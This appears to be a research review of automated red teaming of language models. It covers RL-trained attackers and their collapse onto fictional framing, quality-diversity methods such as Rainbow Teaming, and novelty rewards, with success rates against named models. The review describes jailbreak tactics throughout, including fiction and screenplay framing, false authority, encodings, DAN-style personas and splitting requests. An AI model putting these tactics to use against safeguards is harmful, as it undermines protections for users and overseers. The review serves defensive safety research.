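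### AdvGRPO: strong attackers with few ideas

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied GRPO to red teaming in a system called AdvGRPO. The attackers were open Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main target was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also acted as the judge during training. The reward combined a score for the target's reply with a score for the attack prompt, which had to stay on the requested topic, follow the strategy in the attacker's instructions and read coherently.

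The training worked very well by the usual measure, attack success rate. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours, the largest attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 33.0% to 79.5% with a single message, and from 60.0% to 91.0% in conversations of up to five turns. In conversations, it also succeeded on 82% to 93% of behaviours against three smaller models it had not been trained against.

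The attacks had little variety. The single-message attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and changed only the phrasing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (a word or part of a word).

One remedy was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for uncertainty in the first five tokens whenever the attacker's average entropy fell too low. The other, called OPEFO, rescaled the parts of the update that raised or lowered entropy so that they balanced. The comparison used three attackers trained for 200 steps, with eight attacks per behaviour.

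| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, and raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 turned the output into nonsense. Even at the better setting, the attacker only replaced the novel with a screenplay, a documentary or a training course, and still placed the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. OPEFO left the dominant strategy unchanged. Raising token entropy is a poor way to address this problem because an attacker's next word can be very hard to predict even when it is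 about to describe another novel.

The evidence for the collapse is less precise than this table suggests. All three attackers in the table were already trained, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give no matching diversity figures for an untrained one, so the evidence for lost variety comes from falling entropy and from reading the attacks. The attacker's instructions may also have contributed to the collapse, since they described a strategy and the reward favoured following it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions but did not try it.

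They also trained a defender, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, in alternation with the attacker. With the largest attacker, the success rate of attacks on this defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. The defender was weakest against DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks that tell the model to take on a persona without restrictions, where the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. A defender trained with a different method, AdvGame, reached 10.3% on DAN.

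Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may explain this weakness, since the defender trained against little else. That would be a serious consequence of mode collapse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the narrow attacks. AdvGame differs from AdvGRPO in its whole training procedure, and nobody trained the same defender against a more varied version of the same attacker.

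### Measuring how much variety is lost

Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reproduced the collapse with a simpler reward and a measure that starts from the untrained attacker. The attacker was again a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Success was the only reward, and the instructions described no strategies, so neither the reward nor the instructions could favour a particular framing. The reproduction isn't fully independent because both studies come from Microsoft.

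The measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). At each checkpoint the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 test behaviours. For behaviour *b* after *u* updates, *d*(*b*, *u*) is the average embedding distance between all pairs of valid attacks. ADR compares the total with the total before training:

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*(*b*, *u*) / Σ *d*(*b*, 0), summed over the behaviours *b*

An ADR of 1 means the attacks on a given behaviour are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. ADR compares only attacks on the same behaviour, so a repeated tactic is not obscured by a wide range of topics.

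Tava ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. First-attempt success counts only the first of the eight attacks on each behaviour, run against the original defender.

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | First-attempt success, untrained | First-attempt success, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
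| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Variety rose at first in two of the runs, and ADR reached 1.66 after the second update of run 2. An attacker with hardly any successes to imitate may vary its attacks more as training pushes it away from its failures. By round 12, however, all three runs had lost more than a third of their original variety.

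The dominant tactic also changed, from requests for a change of format to hypothetical framing. An automatic method assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven family descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments, rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three rounds of attacks to 63.2% in the last three. Requests for a change of format, such as a translation or a summary, fell from 53.2% to 15.7%.

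The runs ended with different mixes of attack families, though. In the last batch of attacks, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in run 1 but 32% in run 3, where three other families each had between 17% and 30%. ADR was almost the same in both. Run 3 kept a mix of families, but the attacks had become more similar within each family. A count of tactics would have missed much of this narrowing.

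Two features of the study call for caution. Tava decided to stop at round 12 after seeing that variety had clearly fallen in all three runs, which makes the reported uncertainty ranges look better than they should. ADR also covers both failed and successful attacks, and the untrained attacker failed almost every time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which studies models trained on problems with checkable answers, points out that moving probability from failures to successes is successful learning, and reserves the term "mode collapse" for narrowing among the successes.

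Figures from both of Tava's studies allow a rough estimate of how much variety successful attacks lost. In the training attacks, the overall spread fell to between 66% and 69% of its starting value. The spread among successful attacks was 73% to 87% of the overall spread early in training and 80% to 92% at the end. Multiplying these figures run by run suggests that the spread among successes fell by about 24% to 31%. The estimate is rough because the number of behaviours with enough successes to compare grew during training. It indicates that most of the lost variety was a real narrowing among attacks that work, though this narrowing was somewhat smaller than the drop in ADR.

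### Six candidate causes

The reproduction could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of a changing defender. Tava's follow-up study therefore compared three versions of the experiment, each run once from the same seed. One trained both models as before, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava also re-examined all 72 attacker updates from the three earlier runs.

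| Possible cause | What one would expect if it were the main one | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The defender adapts and blocks some attacks | Little narrowing against a frozen defender | The attacker narrowed sooner |
| Some attacks have a lasting edge in success | Attacks like earlier successes work more often, even against a frozen defender | They did in every version |
| The reward reinforces whatever succeeded | Successful attacks are more alike than all attacks, and later attacks follow them | The first held throughout; support for the second was mixed |
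| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks are more alike than the rest | They were not |
| A few very large updates do the damage | Small updates prevent narrowing | Small updates delayed and reduced it |
| The measure is misleading | The fall disappears after adjusting for attack length | Length explained only part of it |

The three versions narrowed at very different times. An iteration here is one attacker update, and the success columns show the share of all test attacks that worked against the original defender.

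| Version | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The collapse therefore did not require a changing defender. If anything, a changing defender delayed it, though by how much is uncertain. The first two versions were set up identically until after the second iteration, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at that point. The three earlier runs, which also trained the defender, had ADRs of 0.70 to 0.76 at iteration 12, so the new run's 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen version narrowed by 0.40 more than the new run, but by only 0.27 more than the average of all four runs.

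The strongest evidence about the cause comes from the successful attacks, which were more alike than the full set of attacks in all 72 of the earlier updates, including the first. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match from the previous iteration had succeeded than if that match had failed. This advantage was about the same with a frozen defender and did not shrink noticeably after a defender update.

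These conditions match the first toy model, in which one group of attacks works somewhat better and training makes the attacker use it more. The attackers' opening words allow a rough comparison with that model. In the version that trained both models, the most common four-word opening began 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% in iterations 21 to 24, so its odds grew by a factor of about 1.3 per iteration. Attacks with that opening succeeded 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as the others, depending on the period. These numbers are close partly by luck, since the learning rate also affects how fast the opening spreads.

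In the last six iterations, attacks without the common opening still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for those with it. As in the toy model, the attacker had nearly abandoned useful alternatives for a modest advantage.

Even so, Tava did not show that the reward causes the collapse. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they are far from independent. Successful attacks would also resemble each other if only a few tactics worked, even without training. A more direct test is whether a family that does unusually well in one iteration becomes more common in the next. This correlation was weak or absent in the three earlier runs (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01) and stronger in the three new ones (between 0.30 and 0.65).

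Tava did not test a change to the reward with everything else held fixed, or measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. Both models were small and open, and every attack was a single message, so the results may not hold for larger attackers or longer conversations.

Another gap is that the study used only one judge. If that classifier tends to mark harmless fictional answers as harmful, the attacker's preference for fiction could result from judging errors. Results from other studies make this less likely to be the full explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also settled on fiction, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Another attacker, trained against a fixed defender with WildGuard as the judge, came to rely on detailed narrative settings. These judges may share a bias, but a real weakness in how language models handle stories would explain the pattern at least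 as well.

### Attackers that stayed varied

That last attacker comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They used it as a baseline for their system, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. GPT-4o classified about 250 attacks from each attacker using a list of 35 tactics.

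The attacker with a fixed opponent used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the most common tactic of Self-RedTeam's self-play attacker made up 29.8%. Liu and colleagues also calculated an effective number of tactics, which is 2 to the power of the entropy of the tactics' shares. It equals *k* when an attacker uses *k* tactics equally often. It was 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed opponent and 4.6 for Self-RedTeam. By embedding distance, the self-play attacker was slightly more varied than the model it started from.

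This seems to contradict Tava's finding that training the defender only delays the collapse. The results may differ because Tava's defender learned less well. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, so a tactic that became dominant also became less useful. Tava's defender took only about 12 optimisation steps after every second attacker update, and 57% to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded against it in the final iterations. The dominant tactic kept working, so the odds did not reverse the way they did in the toy model with an improving target.

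A changing opponent may not be enough to keep attacks varied, however. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote its attacks and answers directly, without private reasoning. Its attacks were the least varied of all, even less varied than those of the attacker with a fixed opponent, although its defender was learning too. The reward was also broader than in Tava's experiments, with points for keeping the intent of the original request and for making the defender refuse harmless requests. These differences make it hard to attribute the variety to self-play alone.

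In preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker and a single defender against each other. The attacker often collapsed onto one class of strategies, even though the defender was also learning. Training only the attacker made collapse more likely, and the resulting attacks worked less well on other defenders. To counter this, they trained the attacker against many defenders, including some very robust to particular kinds of attack.

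The first toy model suggests why this could help. If family A works better against one defender and family B against another, neither has a constant advantage, and an attacker that can probe its opponent can use both. One of Wallace and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each model. But they do not report measurements that compare variety with one defender to variety with many, and they judged the final attacker's variety by reading its attacks.

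A tester with only one target can change the reward instead. When *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set, the successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model. The success rate fell slightly on goals similar to those in training and rose on unfamiliar ones, but with some settings the added reward made training fail altogether.

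## What is gained by keeping the best attack of each kind?

In FLIRT's ranking, and in attackers trained by reinforcement learning, every attack competes with every other, so a tactic that works slightly better can crowd out the rest. Quality-diversity search sorts attacks into niches and keeps the best one found in each, so an attack competes only with others of its own kind. The method comes from evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them.

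### MAP-Elites, step by step

The best-known form of quality-diversity search is MAP-Elites, which uses a grid. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate it with a search for fast robots. The designer chooses a performance measure, here speed, and a few descriptors, which are the features that should vary, such as height and weight. The designer then divides each descriptor into ranges. Together the ranges form a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. After placing some random solutions in the grid, the algorithm repeats four steps:

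1. It picks a filled cell at random and takes the solution there as the parent.
2. It makes a child by mutating the parent (changing a copy at random) or by combining two parents.
3. It measures the child's performance and its descriptors, which determine the child's cell.
4. If that cell is empty, the child takes it. Otherwise the child replaces the holder only if it performs better.

If *f*(*x*) is the performance of solution *x* and *d*(*x*) is its cell, then

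holder of cell *z* = argmax *f*(*x*), where *x* ranges over all solutions tried so far with *d*(*x*) = *z*

Suppose a red team uses a grid of three topics and three tactics, and the attacker has tried nine attacks. Each number below is the judge's score for one attack, and bold marks the attack kept in each cell.

| | Fiction | Change of format | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.60, 0.80, 0.75, **0.90** | **0.55** | empty |
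| Violence | **0.70**, 0.65 | **0.50** | empty |
| Privacy | empty | empty | **0.15** |

The grid keeps five attacks. A global ranking with five places would keep the attacks that scored 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, all of which use fiction. Even with eight places, it would drop the attack that scored 0.15. The grid keeps this attack because it is the only one so far in its cell.

Because the grid keeps the weak attack, its five attacks score 0.56 on average, compared with 0.76 for the five in the ranking, and one turn in five starts from a parent that hardly works. But the attacker also keeps a tactic it would otherwise have to rediscover. For example, it could turn the weak attack into a request about fraud that makes the same false claim of authority. If the new version scores 0.60, a cell that was empty now holds an attack that works.

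This kind of move between cells is called goal switching. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than a separate search for each cell did. A grid also prevents the accident in the four-slot toy memory, where one of two equally good attack families died out by chance. If the two families belong to different cells, neither can replace the other.

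Empty cells are harder to interpret. As Mouret and Clune point out, either no solution has that combination of features or the search failed to find one. A cell with only a weak attack is similarly ambiguous, because the target may be robust there or the attacker may be bad at finding attacks with that combination.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. The attacker, called the mutator, was a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

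MAP-Elites makes a child and then determines which cell it belongs to, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first. It draws a parent at random, then draws a different cell as the destination, favoring cells whose current prompts score low. The mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style. This directs effort to poorly covered cells, including those in categories that the mutator would otherwise rarely produce. However, the system never checks whether the new prompt has the attack style of the cell it enters.

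A filter then discards the child if it shares too much wording with its parent. If the child passes, the target answers it, and a judge compares this answer with the one the cell's holder obtained. The judge votes several times, seeing the two answers in both orders. The child replaces the holder only if it obtained the more unsafe answer.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the prompts that survived from the more than 30,000 candidates each run produced, in batches of at least 16 per iteration. FLIRT's success rates count every attempt, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

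Coverage, the share of cells that hold anything, is more informative when cells can stay empty. Samvelyan and colleagues measured it for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly, using a grid of topic, question word and question length. The system stored a question that failed to produce an error only if its cell was empty, giving it a score of 0.1 and using it as a starting point for later questions. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch. Its questions also scored higher on average (0.91 against 0.79) and shared less wording.

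Further experiments on Llama 2-chat 7B changed one part of the system at a time. One version ignored past attacks and wrote each prompt from scratch, and another mutated prompts only within their own cell. Both succeeded less often than the full system, which suggests that attacks from one cell help fill others.

Removing the wording filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but the prompts shared much more wording (Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79). Without the filter, the system reused a few strong prompts in many cells. The grid did not prevent this, because two near-copies with different labels never compete. At least some of the variety in Rainbow Teaming's results therefore comes from the filter rather than the grid.

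The last of these experiments replaced the judge that compared two answers with a numerical score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Attacks then succeeded more often according to Llama Guard but less often according to GPT-4, a sign that the search had begun to exploit the classifier's errors. Unlike a comparison, the score also has a maximum. Many attacks in the grid reached it, after which no new attack could beat them and the grid almost stopped changing.

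Samvelyan and colleagues also used the attacks to train the target. They ran 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained it to refuse the prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But in a new search against the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded. The 39% figure is a better guide to how much weakness remained, because the 300 test prompts were written to beat the old model.

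### Storing more in each cell

Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt when another replaces it in its cell. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) also stores in each cell the last three mutated prompts that won their comparison, with a written critique of how well each one worked. The mutator receives this history when it adapts a new prompt to the cell's attack style.

Against Llama 2-chat 7B, on a grid of 11 risk categories and ten attack styles, 74% of Ruby Teaming's prompts succeeded, compared with 54% of Rainbow Teaming's. The gain was concentrated in a few categories. Success rose from 0% to 70% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal, and from 30% to 90% for privacy, but stayed at 40% for violent crimes. An evenness index, which is 1 when successes are spread equally across risk categories, rose from 0.89 to 0.95, but it does not show whether the same tactic was repeated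 across them.

Toh and colleagues also varied the length of the history. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two entries per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. The grid has 110 cells, so the difference between two and three entries is only about three prompts. They don't explain the larger drop at four, which is about 18 prompts. They also didn't test the history without the critiques, so either the history or the critiques could account for the gain over Rainbow Teaming.

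*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell and kept every prompt that a classifier rated as more than 60% likely to have produced an unsafe answer. Against Ministral 8B, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts per run, compared with Rainbow Teaming's 100.

Their abstract gives this number alongside a success rate of 95.55%, but the two figures come from different versions of the system. The 95.55% is for a version that reports only the best prompt in each cell. On the same data, the version that keeps everything succeeded 87.39% of the time, still well above Rainbow Teaming's 54.36%.

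The diversity figures have the same limitation. Both systems scored about 0.84 on a measure based on shared wording, but Dang and colleagues calculated it only for the version with one prompt per cell, because scoring the full set would have taken too much computation. Whether the other 10,000 or so prompts contain many new ideas or mostly variations on a few is therefore unknown.

Rainbow Teaming's results vary greatly between studies, so part of a newer system's lead may come from being compared with a weak version of it. Its success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B was 92% in the original study but 54% when Toh and colleagues reimplemented it. They attribute the gap mainly to their mutator, which was a tenth the size of the original study's. Dang and colleagues used an even smaller mutator, with 3 billion parameters, and measured success rates between 3% and 14% on Gemma 2 9B. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025)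 tested Rainbow Teaming on the specific harmful requests in HarmBench, where it succeeded 71% of the time against Mixtral 8x7B, 16% against GPT-4o and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Specialised attackers and evolving strategies

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined a grid with memory in the attackers' weights. They trained four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Each copy specialised in some of the styles, and the system reassigned the styles every 400 steps based on which ones each copy produced most. The attackers' instructions named a cell, and training rewarded them for harmful answers that matched it. The system stored successful attacks, with room for many prompts per cell, and the attackers continued to learn from them.

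For the evaluation, separate judge models assigned each prompt to a cell. A Rainbow Teaming or Ruby Teaming prompt that missed its intended cell therefore counted only for the cell the judges chose. The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
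| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets (sampling attacks in proportion to reward) | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A cell counts as filled here even if its attack is weak. Dividing the total harmfulness score by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69 for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.52 for Rainbow Teaming. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, the newer system, filled more cells, and its attacks were also stronger on average.

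Part of the improvement came from naming the cell in the attacker's instructions. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker fine-tuned on example attacks covered 60% to 73% of the grid, depending on the target. When the instructions also named the cell, coverage rose to 75% to 83%. The number of specialists mattered much less. On Gemma, two specialists covered 96% of the cells, while four and eight both covered 98%.

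Training rewarded attackers for matching the judges' labels, so the attackers might have learned the judges' quirks instead of real differences in style. Wang and colleagues checked this by relabelling the styles with a model that was not used in training. The total score fell by 2% to 10%, but their system still scored higher than the other two trained methods. They did not test a different list of styles, which they acknowledge could change the results.

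In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) stored strategies instead of finished prompts. Each attack combines parts, such as a main strategy, an optional second one and a way of encoding the text, and a template turns the combination into a prompt. A mutation might swap one encoding for another. Storing strategies makes the grid easy to read, because each cell describes an idea that a safety team can look for.

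The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled only 36 of them and stopped filling new ones after about 20 of its 30 generations. The strongest attacks on GPT-4o-mini combined hypothetical framing with an encoding, while the strongest on Gemini 2.0 Flash were encoded direct requests.

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no attack scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous answer. Mitra points out that the scores then couldn't guide the search, since no stored attack was better than any other. However, the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and it misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 answers. The targets are also several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

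*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents that can use tools. The judge examines the agent's whole sequence of actions, and an attack succeeds only if those actions achieve the harmful goal.

### Niches without a fixed grid

Niches can also form during the search, from similarities between the attacks. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped similar prompts into "species." Normally, both parents of a new prompt came from one randomly chosen species, but the system could combine parents from several species when progress stalled. A species that had gone seven generations without improving could no longer supply parents.

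They compared embedding distance with a second measure of similarity. The second measure counted two prompts as similar if each implied the other, according to a language model trained to detect implication.

They combined each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. In the leader method, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member. In the chain method, a prompt can join by being close to any well-connected member, so a species can include prompts that have little in common but are linked by a series of small steps.

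This gave four configurations, plus a baseline without species. Each had ten runs, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and answered the prompts, and an OpenAI moderation model scored the answers for illicit content. The table gives the median over the ten runs.

| Similarity | Grouping | Average score of top 50 prompts | Species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
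| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding | Chain | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Implication | Chain | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| No species | – | 0.60 | – | – |

The chain method scored higher with both measures of similarity, but the runs varied so much that this may be chance. The 95% interval for its advantage was −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication.

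The top 50 prompts became more alike during the search in every configuration. Having more species did not reliably slow this down. With embeddings, the chain method had fewer species than the leader method but slightly more varied top prompts. With implication, the method with fewer species had slightly less varied top prompts. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of similarity measure had a clearer effect on what the species contained. In a preliminary test of the chain method on 3,139 prompts, 1.7% of grouped prompts were off-topic for their species when similarity was measured by embeddings, compared with 80.6% when it was measured by implication. With implication, intermediate prompts had linked unrelated topics into one huge species.

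The strongest attacks showed the same contrast. With embeddings and chains, the 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9 covered 20 different topics. With implication and chains, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9 but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single seed prompt. The two configurations had the same median score for their top 50 prompts, so a tester looking only at scores would have missed the difference in topic coverage.

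Shelar and Desell caution that they compared whole systems. The leader method also stops using some prompts as parents, for example when a species grows beyond 25 members, while the chain method does not. The chain method used a stricter linking rule with implication than with embeddings, so those two configurations differed in more than their similarity measure. All runs started from the same 50 seeds. None used a grid, so the study can't show whether species work better or worse than fixed cells.

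### Does a grid protect only what its designer named?

The main objection to a grid is that someone must decide in advance which differences matter. *AutoPI* (2026) describes Rainbow Teaming's archive as "hand-defined", and Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation. Mouret and Clune had already qualified their claim of diversity, saying it holds "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space".

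Suppose the attacker discovers a tactic that the three-by-three grid has no column for, such as splitting a request about fraud into several harmless-looking questions, and the attack scores 0.60. If the system files it under fiction, it discards the new attack because the one already in that cell scored 0.90. With a column of its own, the new attack would have been kept. When attacks differ only in ways the grid doesn't track, the system keeps just the highest-scoring one, as a global ranking with a single place would.

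The opposite error is also possible, because a full grid can contain only a few ideas, as in Rainbow Teaming without its wording filter. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, give a general reason to expect this. High-performing solutions tend to have much in common, so the solutions in different cells are likely to come from a small part of the search space. This helps a designer fill a grid quickly, but it means that a red team can't treat the number of filled cells as the number of separate weaknesses.

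The simplest response is to add more descriptors, but a third descriptor with ten values would turn Rainbow Teaming's 100 cells into 1,000, each with a tenth of the attempts. Keeping several prompts per cell, as RainbowPlus does, would let the new tactic stay beside the stronger fictional attack as long as it scored above the threshold. A new tactic that started out weak would still be lost. Neither change would help Mitra's search, which builds every attack from six listed strategies and so can't produce a strategy that isn't on the list.

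A more ambitious approach is to let the system learn its own descriptors. AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm for robots, does this with an encoder, a model that compresses the raw sensor data from each trial into a few numbers. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) explains that AURORA builds its own training data as it searches, so it does not need a ready-made dataset. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes how AURORA alternates between searching and training the encoder. After each round of training, it recalculates the descriptors of everything it has stored.

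Learned descriptors could separate tactics that nobody has named, but they can only reflect differences in the data the search has already produced. An encoder trained on hundreds of fictional fraud requests might learn to distinguish crime novels from screenplays and still have no dimension for false authority. Someone also has to choose the encoder's input, and such a choice can matter a great deal. In Shelar and Desell's preliminary test of the chain method, with the same threshold and rule for linking prompts, the largest species held 14% of the grouped prompts when similarity was measured by embeddings and 88% when it was measured by implication.

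Learned niches can also shift during a search. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) notes that retraining the encoder can change the features of solutions already in the archive. Similarly, *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) observes that niches that emerge from comparisons between solutions are neither even nor consistent from one run to the next. With a fixed grid, a tester can compare two models, or one model before and after a repair, cell by cell. That is a good reason to report results on a fixed grid even when the search uses learned niches.

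## What changes when the attacker is rewarded for novelty?

A grid protects an unusual attack after the attacker has found it, while a novelty reward encourages the attacker to write one in the first place. FLIRT gives the attacker past successes to imitate, but under a novelty reward the attacker gets a smaller reward for an attack that closely matches a stored one.

In its general form, the reward for an attack *x* is

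*R*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + *w* · *N*(*x*)

Here *S* is the judge's score, *N* is the average embedding distance from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours in memory, and *w* is the weight on novelty.

Suppose an attack's reward is its score plus *w* times its distance from its neighbours. One attack rewords an old success, scores 0.90 and lies 0.05 from its neighbours. Another tries a new tactic, scores 0.60 and lies 0.50 away. At *w* = 1, their rewards are 0.95 and 1.10, so training favours the weaker attack. At *w* = 0.5, their rewards are 0.925 and 0.85, so training favours the stronger one. The rewards are equal when *w* is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. If *w* is very high, training can favour a harmless question over both attacks. At *w* = 10, a question that scores 0 but lies 0.9 from everything else gets 9.0, while the two attacks get 1.4 and 5.6.

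Dropping *S* gives novelty search, which rewards a solution only for differing from earlier ones. This can help when the way to a good solution leads through poor ones. But a red team can't rely on it alone, because most texts that differ from past attacks are harmless.

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues borrowed the combined reward from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the idea curiosity-driven exploration.

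### How the reward changes as memory fills

An attacker rewarded for novelty gets less reward each time it repeats an attack, because the stored copies become the attack's nearest neighbours. How fast the reward falls depends on which stored attacks the new one is compared with. Suppose memory holds 1,000 attacks, and a new attack has an average distance of 0.7 from all of them and a distance of 0.5 from each of its 16 nearest neighbours. Suppose also that the attacker keeps writing this attack and the loop stores every copy.

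| Copies in memory | Average distance to all attacks | Average distance to 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.697 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.689 | 0 |

When the reward uses the average over all attacks, it takes 1,000 copies of an attack to halve the reward. Late in a long run, it would take far more.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *DiveR-CT* that, in general, if memory holds *t* attacks, repeating the latest one lowers the average by at most about 2/(*t* + 1). Their own runs produced 512,000 attacks each, so by the end a repeat could lower the average by no more than 0.000004. An attacker that finds an attack far from all the others can therefore keep repeating it for nearly the full reward. Comparing each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours, as Zhao and colleagues do, removes this loophole.

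They present the problem as a flaw in curiosity-driven red teaming, which compares each attack with the whole history. But the formula Hong and colleagues print is a sum, not an average. With a sum, each further copy would add the same penalty at any point in the run.

The choice of what to store also matters. If memory holds every attempt, the attacker has a reason not to repeat its failures. But it also has less reason to retry a promising tactic that failed because of clumsy wording, since a corrected version would be similar to the failed one.

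If memory holds only successes, the attacker can refine a near miss without penalty, but only the success term discourages it from repeating attacks that never work.

A window of recent attacks has another weakness, because an attack counts as new again once it leaves the window. An attacker could alternate between fiction and false authority, returning to each once it has left the window, and earn novelty rewards for both throughout the run.

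### Setting the weight, or avoiding it

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. Its reward combined a toxicity classifier's score for the target's reply with two novelty rewards, one based on wording and one on embeddings. They also added a token-entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

In one experiment, the attacker added a few words to film reviews to make another GPT-2 continue them offensively. The novelty rewards made the attacks much more varied than plain reinforcement learning did, at about the same success rate. When the targets were models that follow instructions, such as the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, the novelty rewards also made the attacks more successful. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective attacks were harder to find on this task, so the attacker gained more from exploring.

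An entropy bonus alone, which doesn't use memory, slightly increased the embedding distance between attacks but did not reduce their shared wording. Sampling at a higher temperature, which also doesn't use memory, helped more, but even a temperature of 2.0 left the attacks much less varied than the novelty rewards did.

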